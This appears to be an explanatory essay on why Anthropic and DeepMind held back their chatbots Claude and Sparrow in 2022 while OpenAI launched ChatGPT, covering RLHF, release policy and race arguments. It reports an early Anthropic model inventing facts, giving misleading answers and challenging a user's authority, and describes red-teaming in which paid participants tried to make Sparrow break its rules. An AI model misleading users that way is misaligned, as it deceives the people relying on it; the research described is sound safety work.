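# Why Anthropic and DeepMind held back their chatbots before ChatGPT, and why OpenAI launched

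## What chatbots did the three labs have before ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in conversation. The San Francisco company OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. Anthropic, a small company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, already had a chatbot named Claude, and DeepMind, a British laboratory within Google's parent company Alphabet, had one named Sparrow, but neither was open to the public. Researchers at all three labs had used much the same method for much the same aims, and all three labs had published papers on the method before ChatGPT appeared.

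### From predicting text to holding a conversation

Each of these chatbots starts from a language model, a program that works through a large amount of text and adjusts itself until it predicts well what comes next. OpenAI announced one such model, GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 also learned to translate, summarize and answer questions, because the internet contains examples of all three.

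A program that only predicts text can write fluently and still make a poor assistant. Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. It was predicting how the text would continue on a random web page, where a list of similar topics would be plausible.

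Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and it can score any number of new answers without further human ranking. Finally, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers more like those that scored well.

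OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Most of the computing power and data for a chatbot therefore went into the underlying language model, and by 2022 all three labs had a large one.

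The labs described this work as making models "aligned", a term with a long and contested history in AI safety. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave a working definition in which an aligned AI is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a real attempt at the task. An honest one gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one does not insult or discriminate, and politely refuses to help build a bomb. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful, and the researchers expected the best behaviour to be a compromise. They wanted an aligned model at the current level of capability as a baseline to work from, but did not think a well-behaved chatbot would solve the problem of aligning far more capable systems.

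OpenAI and DeepMind both took up the definition, with changes. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues adopted all three words but trained their model mainly to follow instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that perhaps the main difference between InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant was that InstructGPT had no training for harmlessness. OpenAI conceded that a model better at following instructions might also be easier to misuse. At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. Bai and colleagues did not train for honesty directly either, because they suspected that techniques other than human feedback would suit it better.

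### The three labs in autumn 2022

OpenAI was the only one of the three labs selling access to a language model. Developers paid to use GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI added an early InstructGPT to the API in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default there on 27 January 2022. OpenAI could therefore train on requests from customers, while Anthropic and DeepMind relied on conversations with people they paid. Only 8.4% of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use were conversation, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) introduced as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, applied the same kind of training to dialogue.

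Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, had resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and together they founded the company in early 2021, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME. For Anthropic's first assistant, Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's question, and the language model continued in the same style. This method used no human feedback. By April 2022, Bai and colleagues had moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers talked with the model about any task they liked and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the worse reply. The team retrained the model about once a week and gave the crowdworkers the new version.

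The name Claude comes from later accounts, which differ slightly on when the first version was trained. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained that version in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. Perrigo writes that the company finished the training that summer. Spring is the safer date because it comes from Anthropic itself, a year before Perrigo's profile, and because the April paper is evidence that the company was already running a conversational assistant by then, though that may not have been the system that became Claude. However, both accounts were written after ChatGPT's success, when having had a rival system early was something to be proud of.

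DeepMind announced a chatbot called Sparrow on 22 September 2022, in *Building safer dialogue agents*, describing it as a "research model and proof of concept". Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it using RLHF and a list of 23 rules, and it could search Google. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher on the project, confirmed to VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed it. Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but it belonged to research groups separate from DeepMind.

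### Between secrecy and open release

A lab can give outsiders partial access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from most closed to most open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, even if the developer has announced it. In a staged release, access widens over a set period. Hosted access lets people type into a model on the developer's servers and read the reply. API access also lets them build on the model and study it more systematically. The last two levels are models that anyone can download and fully open models, which include the training data and code.

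Solaiman's examples include DeepMind's earlier language model Gopher (fully closed), GPT-2 (staged), ChatGPT (hosted) and GPT-3 (API). To describe the events of 2022, the table divides the closed end of this scale into finer steps and lists them beside Solaiman's levels. It omits the downloadable end because none of these chatbots could be downloaded.

| Step | Who can use the system | Solaiman's level | Example |
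|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and paid testers | Fully closed | Claude, from spring 2022 |
| Paper without access | The same, though anyone can read how it works | Fully closed | Sparrow, September 2022 |
| Closed test | A limited group of outside users | Hosted, with entry restricted | Google's LaMDA, November 2022 |
| Paid developer access | Customers who build products on it | API | InstructGPT, default from January 2022 |
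| Open public access | Anyone who signs up | Hosted | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |

The last two rows are in the opposite order to Solaiman's. That scale measures how much an outsider can do with a model, and a developer with an API can do more than someone typing into a web page, so ChatGPT was a slightly more closed release than InstructGPT. But far more people can use a web page, because it requires no programming, and ChatGPT was the release that brought such a system to the general public. Solaiman noted that an easy conversational interface lets a broader range of people try the model but also raises more concern about misuse.

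Claude's place in the top row also needs a qualification, because Anthropic kept the system to itself but had published its training method. Bai and colleagues described the training in detail, printed sample conversations and released the data from their helpfulness sessions. A rival with a large language model could have built something similar from the paper, though outsiders had no experience of using Claude itself.

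The labs' choices in 2022 matched their usual practice. In Solaiman's survey, Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, and OpenAI was the company that most often offered partial access.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had once held back a model too. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released a version less than a tenth of that size. It worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

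In May 2019 OpenAI made this a policy of staged release. It published a larger version that month, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, selected partners studied the unreleased versions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

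MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported mixed reactions to the staged release of GPT-2. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2 as a recent graduate, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The absence of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile, because it could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release on the grounds that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them.

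Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei were among the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement, and all three went on to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the May update, later worked out the "helpful, honest and harmless" definition there. So several of the people who kept Claude back in 2022 had already been through one attempt to withhold a language model. But OpenAI said publicly in 2019 what it had built and what it was not releasing, whereas Anthropic explained its decision about Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

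### Timeline, December 2021 to March 2023

- **December 2021:** Anthropic publishes its definition of an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.
- **27 January 2022:** OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on its API.
- **4 March 2022:** OpenAI's researchers post the InstructGPT paper.
- **April 2022:** Anthropic publishes its paper on an assistant trained with RLHF.
- **Spring 2022:** Anthropic trains the first version of Claude, by its own later dating.
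- **22 September 2022:** DeepMind announces Sparrow.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- **8 March 2023:** Anthropic states publicly that it had Claude in spring 2022, and that it has since begun deploying it.
- **March 2023:** Anthropic launches Claude 1, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

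## Why did Anthropic keep Claude internal in 2022?

Anthropic did not tell the public in 2022 that it was holding a chatbot back. It explained why in 2023, 2024 and 2026, after ChatGPT's success. But the company published three research papers between December 2021 and April 2022, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-wrote all three. The papers describe the assistant that Anthropic was testing and what its staff thought about releasing such systems, so they help check what Amodei and the company said later.

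### What Anthropic had built by April 2022

In December 2021 the assistant was still an ordinary language model, with 52 billion parameters, that imitated a set of sample conversations. None of the samples contained a refusal, yet Askell and colleagues found that the model often avoided harmful behaviour. It also made things up. In a conversation printed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a user asked the model to say something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems, including IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and got the details wrong. When the user asked whether the examples were correct, the model gave misleading answers and challenged the user's authority.

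The April 2022 version, which Anthropic trained with RLHF, was much better. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of replies, and collected about 118,000 judgements of which reply was more helpful and about 44,000 judgements of which was more harmful. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers tracked progress with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often crowdworkers will prefer one model's replies to the other's. Weekly retraining raised the scores significantly, and models trained to be harmless as well as helpful were much harder to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained only to be helpful.

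The team also compared the assistant with professional writers. It hired them to write ideal conversations between a user and an assistant, then removed each writer's final answer and had the model write its own. The model produced 17 answers to each prompt, a scoring program ranked them, and the researchers used the middle one to avoid picking a flattering example. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answer to the writer's about 57% of the time. A version that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful won 51% of its comparisons with the writers.

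Bai and colleagues warned against making too much of this. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", and the crowdworkers did so little fact-checking that they often preferred replies with broken web links. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, the model answered yes and defended the answer when the researcher objected. The team had studied the model's average behaviour but not yet its worst-case behaviour. They also worried that their methods might make a model aligned only "on the surface". These were reasons not to release the assistant, regardless of what other companies were doing.

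It is harder to tell how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was. The crowdworkers compared the assistant with Anthropic's own earlier models and with the writers, so their ratings don't measure the gap between it and InstructGPT, which OpenAI's customers were already using. Claude may also have been a later and better system than the one in the April paper. Perrigo describes it as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, but that description comes from a profile published two years later.

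### The method was public

Anthropic kept the model to itself but shared more than its training method and helpfulness data. Askell and colleagues put their sample conversations and some of their tests online. Bai and colleagues promised to release their harmlessness data later, and complained that other alignment researchers did not usually share their data. They argued that safety would suffer if knowledge of how to align advanced systems stayed "siloed" in separate organisations, or if companies treated it as a commercial advantage.

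In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that made AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but it did publish research on making them safer. RLHF belongs in both categories. Bai and colleagues found that it improved their larger models on almost every test of ability, and they expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable" than the originals. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that RLHF generates economic value, but maintained that developing it was safety research.

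Readers of the April paper therefore learned that a large language model could become a good general assistant with almost no loss in performance, but not whether millions of people would want to use one.

### How the explanation changed

Anthropic first explained this publicly in the same March 2023 statement, *Core views on AI safety*. The company wrote that it had decided to prioritize safety research with Claude over public deployment. It had since begun to deploy the chatbot because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

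Anthropic did such research. *Constitutional AI*, which it published in December 2022, describes an attempt to take assistants trained with RLHF only to be helpful and make them harmless too, using feedback from an AI system instead of from crowdworkers, as in earlier work. According to Anthropic, this method would not have been possible without the earlier work on RLHF, and it works only on large models. A capable private assistant was therefore useful for safety research in 2022.

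But safety research doesn't explain the remark about the gap. If Anthropic had only wanted time to study Claude, the quality of other companies' chatbots wouldn't have affected when it was ready. The gap matters if the company was worried about being the first to show people something new. Just before the passage on Claude, Anthropic says it tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which supports this reading. Elsewhere in the statement, the company warns that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic was already writing about races in March 2023, but it did not yet give them as its reason for withholding Claude.

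By the time of Perrigo's 2024 profile, avoiding a race had become the main reason given. Perrigo writes that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing Claude, chose to continue internal safety testing, and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

Amodei sounded more certain in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared it would "kick off an arms race" and not have enough time to build the systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", a gap between what a lab's private system can do and what the public and rivals have seen. Anthropic waited until another company had released a chatbot, then decided that the arms race had begun and that it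 could release its own. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months".

The three accounts are compatible, since a company could want to study its model, avoid showing off a new capability and avoid starting a race. But the emphasis shifted from Anthropic's own research to the effect on its competitors, and the benefit Amodei claimed grew from nothing specific to a few months for the whole world. The later accounts also make the decision look more public-spirited, which is a reason to give the 2023 statement more weight where they differ, although Anthropic also wrote that statement after ChatGPT's release, while bringing its own chatbot to market.

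The accounts also imply that Anthropic held Claude back for different lengths of time. Anthropic dates Claude's training to spring 2022, which would mean it had a chatbot for at least five months before ChatGPT appeared. Perrigo dates the training to the summer and puts Amodei's decision not to release Claude "some three months" before ChatGPT, which would mean around the end of August. Both accounts could be true if the company trained a first version in spring and considered releasing an improved one in summer.

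### The argument about a race

Amodei's explanation depends on four claims:

1. A public release of Claude would show rivals what was possible.
2. Rivals would hurry to release chatbots of their own.
3. Companies in a hurry would test their systems less.
4. Waiting would buy time that someone could use to make the systems safer.

Anthropic had some evidence in early 2022 that labs followed one another. Ganguli and colleagues drew up a timeline of language models on the scale of GPT-3. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea made a burst of similar announcements. The researchers connected this to scaling laws, which are regular mathematical relationships between a model's average performance and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A company can use these laws to estimate in advance what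 it would cost to match a given result, which makes a large investment less risky.

Claude was a different case because Anthropic had already published the method. Amodei also said in 2026 that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He probably meant that they had strong models of their own, in which case they would have learned little about the technology from Claude, but they could still have learned about demand. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers might not be able to predict which applications would flourish and which would fail. Anthropic therefore had the most to fear from a successful release, which would have shown every lab that people wanted chatbots.

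Releasing Claude might have made rivals hurry. Ganguli and colleagues gave three motives for building and releasing large models: money, scientific research and prestige. The prestige of an impressive model could help a company recruit scarce researchers and sell unrelated services. The group concluded that developers had strong incentives to release models even when they were very uncertain about what the models could do.

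However, those incentives existed whether or not Anthropic released anything. The same paper predicted that over the next few years more and more organisations would build ever-larger models and have strong motivations to deploy them, despite the potential for harm. If that was right, another company would launch a chatbot before long. Anthropic's argument therefore held only if its rivals were eager enough to react to Claude, but not eager enough to launch without that prompt. Its own researchers had given good reasons to believe that rivals would react and to doubt that they would otherwise wait.

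Large models are hard to test because particular abilities can appear suddenly, even though average performance is predictable. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A developer who had tested only the smaller versions would not have expected the full model to do so well.

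Some of these abilities are harmful. In one experiment, the researchers asked Anthropic's own language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the researchers thought no language model should. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts had used. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers expected large models to have many other undiscovered abilities of this kind, and a developer needs time to look for them.

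There were also no agreed standards for a safe release, so each company had to invent its own. Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to "building the plane as it is taking off". They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had released without proper scrutiny and that produced hateful language. Tay is good evidence that too little testing causes harm, but the paper offered no evidence that competition had cut the testing short. That part of the argument was a reasonable assumption about how companies behave under pressure.

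Ganguli and colleagues had recommended several steps a lab could take before releasing a model, including hiring people to attack it, publishing what they found, and agreeing on good practice with other developers. Anthropic could do the testing and publishing alone, and Bai and colleagues had already made a start. Agreeing on standards required other organisations to know that a decision was coming. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic said nothing publicly about Claude, so governments and most other researchers had no particular reason to use the months it was trying to give them. Its silence was consistent with its fear, however, because rivals would have learned from an announcement that a powerful chatbot existed.

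A private system also gets less testing from outsiders. Askell and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should let people probe a general assistant "in any way whatsoever", because it could fail in so many ways. Anthropic's paid testers did some of this probing in 2022, but far more people would have tried a public chatbot.

### The debate among staff

Accounts of Anthropic's internal discussion give little detail. In *Anthropic*, a profile in the Indian magazine Open, Singh (2026) writes that employees discussed on Slack whether to release Claude. Some wanted to wait because they worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and nobody would spend long testing the next ones. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. Singh was writing four years later, names no source for the exchange, and does not report the opposing arguments.

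Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had much closer access and spent several weeks at Anthropic's headquarters before it released a new version of its chatbot. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023) describes the "nervous energy" there and is good evidence that the staff's anxiety about AI was real and continued after Anthropic had begun competing with OpenAI.

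But opinions varied. *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic*, a post on an internet forum for people interested in doing good effectively, quotes Roose's conversation with Ben Mann, a co-founder who had led work on the interface that crowdworkers used to talk to the assistant. Mann said that when he first talked to Claude, he was "blown away" by its intelligence and empathy. He expected language models to do far more good than harm, and told Roose, "I'm actually not too concerned." He hoped for a "safety race", in which each company would try to show that its model was the safest.

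Mann's hope suggests an argument for releasing Claude early. If companies imitate whoever goes first, a careful lab could set a good example by launching first, and its rivals might then compete on safety as well as speed. Mann was speaking in 2023, after the launch, so his remarks don't show which side he took in 2022. They do show that a founder could expect competition between labs to turn out well, whereas Anthropic withheld Claude on the assumption that it would turn out badly.

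### Staff, computing power and money

Anthropic may also have waited because it had few staff to spare, though it didn't give this reason in any of its three explanations. Thirty-one people signed the paper by Bai and colleagues, so well over half of the company's roughly 50 employees worked on a single research project. Their jobs included training models, maintaining the computing cluster and managing crowdworkers. A public chatbot would have needed people to keep it running, deal with abuse and answer complaints, and Anthropic would have had to move them from research or hire them.

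Computing power could also have been a constraint, because a free public chatbot might use a great deal of what Anthropic needed for training. Ganguli and colleagues listed money and engineering talent among the main barriers to developing and deploying large models. Anthropic has not said how much computing power it had to spare in 2022, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

These limits explain why Anthropic might not have wanted to open a free chatbot to everyone. They explain less well why it did not sell Claude to a few customers that summer. Doing so would have required fewer staff and less computing power than a free public chatbot, and it would have brought in revenue.

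Lack of money is a weaker explanation, at least for the summer. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, according to Singh. Perrigo puts FTX's own investment at $500 million, which would be most of the round. Anthropic therefore had ample new funding around the time it trained the first Claude, and did not need to sell a product immediately.

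Anthropic's investors may also have been unusually willing to wait. Perrigo reports that several early funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Bankman-Fried identified with it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI and would release only "second-best" models. If this is true, launching the first chatbot of its kind would have gone against what some backers expected, and the 2023 remark about a smaller gap would describe a policy they had already heard about. However, the critic thinks Anthropic broke its word, and the claim concerns impressions more than written promises.

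FTX collapsed in November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This was too late to influence Amodei's decision that summer. The collapse could have affected the last few weeks of waiting, when Anthropic's largest recent investor was bankrupt and the future of FTX's stake was uncertain, but neither Anthropic nor Amodei has given it as a reason.

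## Why did DeepMind never release Sparrow?

DeepMind announced Sparrow ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared, described it in a long paper, and explained at the time why the public could not use it. This makes its reasons for holding back in 2022 easier to establish than Anthropic's, but what happened afterwards is less clear. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the lab was considering a limited release that year. The release never happened, and neither DeepMind nor Google appears to have announced that it was cancelled.

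### How Sparrow worked

DeepMind began building Sparrow by giving its language model Chinchilla a hand-written sample conversation to continue, much as Anthropic had done with its first assistant. The sample included searches. To look up a fact, Sparrow wrote a query, and DeepMind's software ran it on Google and added a passage of up to 500 characters from one web page to the conversation. Sparrow used the passage to write its answer, and the user saw the answer and the passage side by side.

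The other addition was a set of 23 short rules for good behaviour. Anthropic had asked about harm in general, whereas Glaese and colleagues asked people about each rule separately. Some rules forbade threats, stereotypes or financial advice, and one barred Sparrow from claiming feelings or opinions. Thompson's *DeepMind Sparrow Dialogue model* lists several that dealt with ordinary competence, including staying on topic and avoiding needless repetition. The team based the rules about harm on published research and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice.

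Paid participants did two jobs. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, DeepMind showed them a single rule, asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether they had succeeded. Naming a rule worked better than asking people to provoke any kind of harm, because few of them would otherwise have thought of, for example, coaxing the model into giving financial advice. Participants also agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they judged harm in general (0.37).

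Each job produced data for its own reward model. The preference model scored a reply by how much people would like it, and the rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a particular rule. DeepMind needed both, because training a model only to please people made it break the rules more often. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow also generated both sides of conversations and trained on hostile questions that another copy of Chinchilla had written.

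The best version of Sparrow used the two reward models again whenever it replied. It drafted eight answers, four without searching and four from search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here P is the preference model's score for the answer, A is the average preference score, and each r is the probability that the answer follows a particular one of the n rules. The first part equals one half for an average answer and approaches 1 for a strongly preferred one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. Breaking a single rule does not disqualify an answer. With 23 rules, an answer that almost certainly broke one (r = 0.01) and perfectly followed the rest would lose only about 18% of its score, and a somewhat higher preference score could make up for that. The method also took a lot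 of computation, since Sparrow had to write and score eight answers to deliver one.

### How well it performed

In the first main test, participants judged whether Sparrow's factual answers were plausible and supported by the passage beside them. Of the answers that came with a passage, 78% were both. The figure was 61% for Chinchilla when DeepMind gave it only the sample conversation and forced it to search every time.

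The 78% is easy to misread because it covers only the answers where Sparrow offered a passage as evidence. Sparrow did so on 84% of the turns where participants thought it needed to, so roughly two thirds of the factual questions got an answer with good evidence. Some of the omissions were reasonable, as when Sparrow declined a medical question. DeepMind described the 78% more loosely in its announcement, as the rate at which Sparrow gave plausible, supported answers to factual questions.

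An answer could also meet both conditions and still be false, because Glaese and colleagues did not check whether the websites were trustworthy. Some of the researchers therefore fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow themselves. They rated 82% of its answers true or mostly true, including 63% rated fully true. The figures for Chinchilla without search were 63% and 44%. Nobody in these conversations was trying to make Sparrow give false answers, and the researchers conceded that anyone who tried could easily find errors.

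In the second main test, participants tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules, and they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original dialogue model had broken the rules about three times as often. However, training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suspected that Sparrow was finding persuasive web pages, including forum posts, to back up medical claims or prejudices. They had also collected less data on the more distressing rules, to protect the participants. Many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded answers that broke them.

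The list of rules had gaps too. When DeepMind asked people to look for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a type of harm that no specific rule covered.

Sparrow's rules applied to individual answers, so they could not prevent a bias that appeared only across many of them. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists. To measure such bias, the researchers used sets of questions that invite a stereotyped answer and scored the model from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it). Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one set. On ambiguous questions in another set, where the right answer was "I don't know", the score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the trained model gave that answer less often. These increases are small, but they show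 that training a chatbot to be more helpful and harmless can make it more biased. The bias was much larger on a third set, but training had not caused it. Both the original and the trained model were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted the stereotype.

### Would these results have ruled out a release?

Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", so by their own standard it was not ready to be a product in September 2022.

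OpenAI used a different standard for release. It was already selling InstructGPT, which had not been trained for harmlessness, and it released ChatGPT that November even though it often stated falsehoods with confidence. Unlike ChatGPT at launch, Sparrow could search the web and show its sources. But nobody ran the same tests on both systems, so we can't tell which was safer. Sparrow's 8% failure rate under attack helps little, because such a rate depends on how hard the attackers try.

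The results gave DeepMind the most reason not to offer Sparrow to everyone as a source of information, because people would have asked it about their health and legal problems, where training had helped least. They gave it much less reason to avoid a closed test. DeepMind wrote that a better set of rules would need advice from experts and from "a diverse array of users and affected groups", and a few thousand chosen users, clearly warned about errors, could have supplied some of that advice. The results alone would not have stopped a lab that was keen to release Sparrow.

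### The reasons DeepMind gave in 2022

Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the project, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind was keeping Sparrow back because it had "a lot of biases" and other flaws. He would not speculate on whether Sparrow might end up in a digital assistant or a more specialised product, saying "We're not close to there." He also thought that DeepMind's researchers should not decide the rules by themselves, and the lab had not yet worked out who else should be involved.

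Irving made his statement before ChatGPT's release, when DeepMind did not yet have a rival's success to explain, and the Sparrow paper documents the flaws he had in mind. His statement is therefore better evidence of why a company held back its chatbot than anything Anthropic has said about Claude.

DeepMind also had less to gain from a release than Sparrow's resemblance to ChatGPT suggests. The researchers had chosen conversation partly to build experience for a longer-term project, in which AI systems would help people judge the behaviour of other AI systems. That research needed careful participants more than millions of users. In one of the team's discussions, a researcher objected that Sparrow's reply to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it did not. Another then noticed that Sparrow had said it was clearly not male,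 when it should have made plain that it had no gender. The team hoped that future chatbots could supply corrections like these when human judges missed something.

### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google had been holding back chatbots for longer than DeepMind. It described a conversational model called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but opened neither to the general public. Two of the engineers behind this work, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which soon offered a public chatbot. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had grown frustrated with Google's reluctance to release their work.

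LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The episode was an early sign of how strongly a fluent chatbot could affect even someone who worked with the technology. Google still went ahead with outside testing, and by that autumn a limited number of people could use LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which restricted it to a few set activities.

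Google ran other small tests. The novelist Robin Sloan tried a writing assistant that the company's researchers had built, and told Fortune (2023) that such tools raised his expectations and then disappointed him "in a thousand little ways". So a closed test of Sparrow would have been quite normal within Alphabet.

ChatGPT's popularity made Google's staff question this approach. At a company meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the "reputational risk" obliged Google to act "more conservatively than a small startup", as Entrepreneur reported, citing CNBC. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, argued that errors would harm Google more than they would harm OpenAI. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*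 links this argument to the billions of people who use Google's search results. Pichai and Dean still told staff that Google wanted to put the technology into real products.

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, presented the matter as one of public safety. At a conference that month, he spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", according to Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*. Pichai and Dean's remarks about reputation are probably more candid about Google's thinking, because they were answering their own employees, some of whom thought the company had made a mistake, while Manyika was addressing an outside audience.

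These executives were discussing Google's models, and it is uncertain how much their view affected decisions about Sparrow, because Alphabet ran DeepMind as a separate company. DeepMind had an internal ethics committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, which referred disagreements to DeepMind's own leaders. When TIME asked what would happen if those leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, Ibrahim said only that the issue had not yet come up. But in 2021 Alphabet had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind an independent legal structure, and DeepMind would probably have needed Google's consent to release a chatbot that relied on Google Search.

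### Safety, reputation, search revenue and research culture

The evidence from 2022 best supports safety as the reason. But safety can't be the whole explanation, because Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023 even though Bard, like Sparrow, could make things up. Alphabet treated such flaws as a reason to wait only until a competitor released a chatbot.

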